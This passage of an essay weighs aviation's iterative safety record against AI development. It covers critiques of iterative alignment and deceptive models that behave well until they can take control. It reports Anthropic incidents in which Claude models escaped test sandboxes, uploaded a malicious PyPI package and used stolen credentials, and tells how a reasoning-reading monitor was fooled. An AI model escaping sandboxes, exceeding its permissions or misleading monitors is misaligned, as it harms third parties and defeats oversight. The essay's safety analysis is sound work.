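OpenAI's corrections also left gaps. On 21 July 2026, the day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The escape, which led to the Hugging Face attack, happened during a cybersecurity test rather than ordinary office use, so it doesn't show that the repairs had failed, but models were still getting out of sandboxes in ways OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

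Aviation became safe by iteration, if testing and staged release count as iteration. But under that definition, most of the iteration behind flight software took place on the ground, before passengers depended on it, and an authority had to accept the result before staged release began.

The formulas for clean hours show why the order matters. Suppose a company monitors a million sessions with a new model, sees no dangerous failure, and then releases it for a billion more. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next billion sessions also have no dangerous failure is about 0.1 percent (1 million/1,001 million). If the company had good reason beforehand to be 95 percent confident that the model had no dangerous faults, the chance would be at least 95 percent. Nobody knows how to justify that much confidence in a large model, and OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive"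 for later ones.

### If it means only that theory was not enough

The weak version of the argument is that people had to build aircraft before they could make them safe. Crawford defends it well in *Developing a technology with safety in mind* (The Roots of Progress). The Wright brothers could not have learned how to control an aircraft from any theory of the time, so they had to build something and try it.

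Flight software fits this version too. Committees could write and improve DO-178 only because companies had already written flight software and argued with authorities over how to approve it.

But the people most worried about AI also accept the weak version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction. In an essay on MIRI's website, he writes that people could work out how to control very powerful AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also says developers can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems, but he objects that they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

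The weak version supports building and testing something, but it doesn't establish how powerful that thing should be or how many people to expose to it. The Wrights chose machines and places that made a fall less dangerous. Samuel Langley, a better-funded rival, concentrated on power before control, and his last attempt crashed into the Potomac River.

Crawford adds that the Wrights were lucky that anyone could see flying was dangerous. Early X-ray technicians, by contrast, calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and many eventually had their hands amputated.

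### What correction needs

Correcting mistakes makes a technology safer only if people survive the failures, notice them, and find their causes, and if the lessons apply to the next design. Aviation has not always met these conditions.

| Condition | When aviation met it | When it didn't, or was slow to |
|---|---|---|
| Enough survives to correct the mistake | Every crash so far has left investigators, other aircraft and a working industry | Never |
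| Someone notices the problem | The JetBlue upset in 2025 led to a fix for thousands of aircraft within weeks | A unit on the Malaysia Airlines 777 hid a broken sensor for four years |
| Investigators find the cause | The water tank at Farnborough revealed metal fatigue in the Comet | After the Elba crash, engineers suspected fire, and another Comet broke up |
| The lesson applies to the next design | Other manufacturers changed how they tested fuselages after the Comet crashes | Lessons about aluminium say little about composites |

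In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) gives several ways people can fail to notice or understand a problem with AI. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard looks better but customers have the same problems as before.

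He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same effect. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This corrects mistakes the raters see but also rewards mistakes they overlook, so the remaining problems are harder to find.

Aviation has some protection against this, because pilots can report problems anonymously and without punishment. A model's training has no obvious equivalent. Developers can keep some tests out of training, but if they use the results to choose between versions of a model, they may still select for problems the tests miss.

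Wentworth also describes people who don't know what to look for. In one example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, and the generator works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb until the plans have spread worldwide. Even when people do look for harm, the evidence can come too late, as with leaded petrol, which took decades to be clearly recognized as harmful.

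One objection is that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that humanity survived only because it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology.

Max Harms, who also works on AI safety, answered this essay in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms imagines a careful team that starts with a fairly capable AI system that is still mostly under control and tries to make it reliably accept correction. Each new test the system passes is some evidence that it does, much as a student who solves many kinds of equation probably understands algebra.

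Wentworth replies that training rewards a system for appearing to search its own thinking for flaws, which may be easier than actually searching. He also argues that people who measure something easy in place of something hard often aren't measuring what they think they are.

Harms puts the risk of failure at 25 percent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent from deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent from confusion about what the team is aiming for. If these are independent, the chance of success is

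0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11 percent

Harms offers these numbers tentatively. They count against Wentworth's certainty that the approach must fail, but Harms still says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless.

### Failures that nobody can correct

Every aviation failure has left people alive who could correct the mistake. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers can't count on this, so they must get things right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if they had got it wrong.

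The calculation for an aircraft fleet can show how much this matters. In the earlier example, engineers needed about ten failures to find and repair five dangerous faults. If one failure in 100 destroys an aircraft, they expect to lose 0.1 aircraft, and the industry continues either way. Suppose instead that some proportion c of failures can never be corrected because nobody is left to do it. The chance of getting through ten failures is then

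(1 − c)^10

This chance is about 90 percent if c is one in 100, 35 percent if it is one in ten, and 0.1 percent if it is one in two. Unlike with a fleet, repairs made after a catastrophe can't make up for it, so they don't raise this chance.

For today's systems, c is presumably tiny. Yudkowsky claims that it rises steeply as AI becomes more capable, and that some problems won't appear until it has risen. For example, a system might behave well until it is able to take control, because only then would it have a reason to misbehave. Developers could try to produce such problems early, in safe conditions, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and reproduce them realistically, and the solutions would have to keep working in the more powerful system.

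Some failures also destroy the means of correcting them. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* begins with Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Engineers could update its software from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to help with its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the data used to point the antenna. The engineers lost contact with the lander, so they couldn't send a correction.

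Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, doubts that there is one fatal threshold. His essay *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* discusses a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Barak writes that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest the world is like this. He also complains that the book covers accidents with spacecraft and nuclear reactors but leaves out the spacecraft that returned safely and the reactors that worked.

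One reader replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point developers still have to go from systems whose failures they can study to systems whose failures would kill them. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, argues that any lesson from the earlier systems depends on an untested theory of how AI changes as it becomes more capable.

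It is unclear how serious this problem is. A review in Lawfare argues that the book's conclusion rests on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The third matters most for iteration, because if developers first see many survivable versions of the dangerous problems, the step to systems whose failures would be fatal may be small.

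Flight software gives some support to both sides. The code in the A320 and the Boeing 777 was good enough the first time passengers depended on it, so engineers can get something complicated right without first learning from deaths. But they could read the code and check it against written requirements. Those requirements were sometimes wrong at first, and Yudkowsky fears AI with the wrong goals, a problem closer to a wrong requirement than to a coding error.

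### An investigation of AI incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long assessment of four incidents. It is one of the best available examples of learning from incidents in AI.

In each incident, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a computer and find a secret. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because someone had set up the environment wrongly. The models then broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database.

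Anthropic took several attempts to find the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three. That search missed a set of records, and staff found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so much on what the models wrote. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames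 a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and a tendency to carry on with a task even when it could cause harm.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming it had permission. When researchers replayed the incident, the model acted against the real site in about 69 percent of runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.

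After the incidents, Anthropic built new tests that recreate parts of them in simulation. The table lists the models in the order Anthropic uses.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
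| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the improvement may only have undone a recent deterioration, as the A320's software fix did. Anthropic is cautious about these results because an AI system runs the tests and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

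### What carries over to the next model

The lessons that carry over most easily concern the model's surroundings. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it moved its riskier hacking tests to better-isolated computers and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, and to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions rather than "You do not have internet access". A sealed sandbox is useful whichever model is inside it, though a more capable model may find a hole that an earlier one couldn't.

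Monitors that read a model's reasoning carry over less reliably from one model to another. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The same monitor had flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack, even with the reasoning visible.

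Lessons about training are harder to judge. Anthropic had removed some exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded a model for giving up on impossible tasks, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more exercises of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased. The released version scored about 4.1.

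This is evidence that the exercises help, and developers can use them again. But Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning and doesn't fully understand why it was so severe in Mythos 5. The Comet investigators could show where the metal cracked and why a thicker skin would help. A drop in how often a behaviour appeared in Anthropic's tests is a weaker reason to expect a different model to behave well in a new situation.

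In the spring of 2026, before the incidents were known, Anthropic stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of them for defects. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic says this work did not cover its tests of models, especially tests that used another company's environment, as those in all four incidents did. The checks before release did not reveal the risk either, because nobody had tried a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

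Downer's warning that designs need to be stable applies to AI. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and the company had newer ones by the time it published the assessment. If Downer is right, an industry that replaces its designs this quickly can copy aviation's reporting and investigation without getting the same results.

### Should AI be certified first, as flight software was?

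Some people argue instead that AI should need approval before release, because flight software needs approval before it carries passengers and has an excellent record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes a detailed proposal of this kind.

They note that no commercial crash has been blamed on software certified under DO-178, and that aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion per hour. They conclude that "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are structurally possible" for very complex systems. For AI, they want an authority to set an acceptable failure rate and describe the conditions the system must handle. Developers would then use statistical tests to show that the system meets the limit, without having to look inside it.

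DO-178's record can't support this conclusion. The figure of one in a billion comes from the rules for aircraft systems, while DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Nobody has measured a flight program against the figure before approving it. Authorities relied on people who checked the requirements, read the code and traced one to the other. The good record comes from software approved this way, but Levy and Perl would replace this inspection with sampling.

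Their example is a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians. The test takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies and records how confident the network is in its leading wrong answer for each. If these values follow a bell curve, the curve gives an estimate of how often the wrong answer would win. Developers average the results over many images and add a margin of error. For a margin t and a chance α that the true average lies above it, the number of images needed is

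n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Levy and Perl suggest 99 percent confidence, which makes α 0.01, and a limit of one in a billion. The margin t can't exceed that limit, so t is at most 10⁻⁹ and n is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures would take about 4.6 billion images if no failures occurred, which is far fewer but still a great many realistic images to collect.

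The bell curve is another weak point. A failure rate of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a few thousand samples can't show whether the curve still fits that far out. In one check on a language model, the method estimated 94.44 percent where the true figure was 94.61. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the failure rate that Levy and Perl want to verify.

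Their proposal makes more sense with a less ambitious limit. For one failure in 1,000, the same formula gives 2.3 million images, which a company could plausibly test. The proposal would also force the authority to say publicly how much risk it accepts, which current AI laws leave vague. But the certificate would cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. The same weakness let the Lufthansa A320 run off the runway at Warsaw.

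Other forms of certification don't need a failure rate. For example, an authority could judge a company's safety case, which is a written argument that its system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety cases in aviation rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers often discover what a general-purpose AI model can do only after training it, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. The paper therefore proposes safety cases that developers keep updating as they learn more.

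The case for certifying AI the way aviation certifies software thus depends on AI resembling aviation, as does the case for iteration. But aviation authorities also withhold approval unless the manufacturer shows that a new design is safe enough, and this doesn't depend on the resemblance. EASA followed the practice when it said it would not initially accept learned components at Levels A and B.

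In most places, AI companies have no such rule to follow. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's statement on iterative deployment leans towards releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* similarly argues that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't, and that uncertainty does not justify running an experiment that might kill everyone.

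OpenAI answers that nobody can learn to make AI safe from theory alone, and that it may restrict or withhold models whose risks become unacceptable. The first claim is the weak version of the argument from aviation, and it is true. De Havilland also had to learn from experience, but it could have run its long fatigue test on the Comet's cabin before the plane carried paying passengers.
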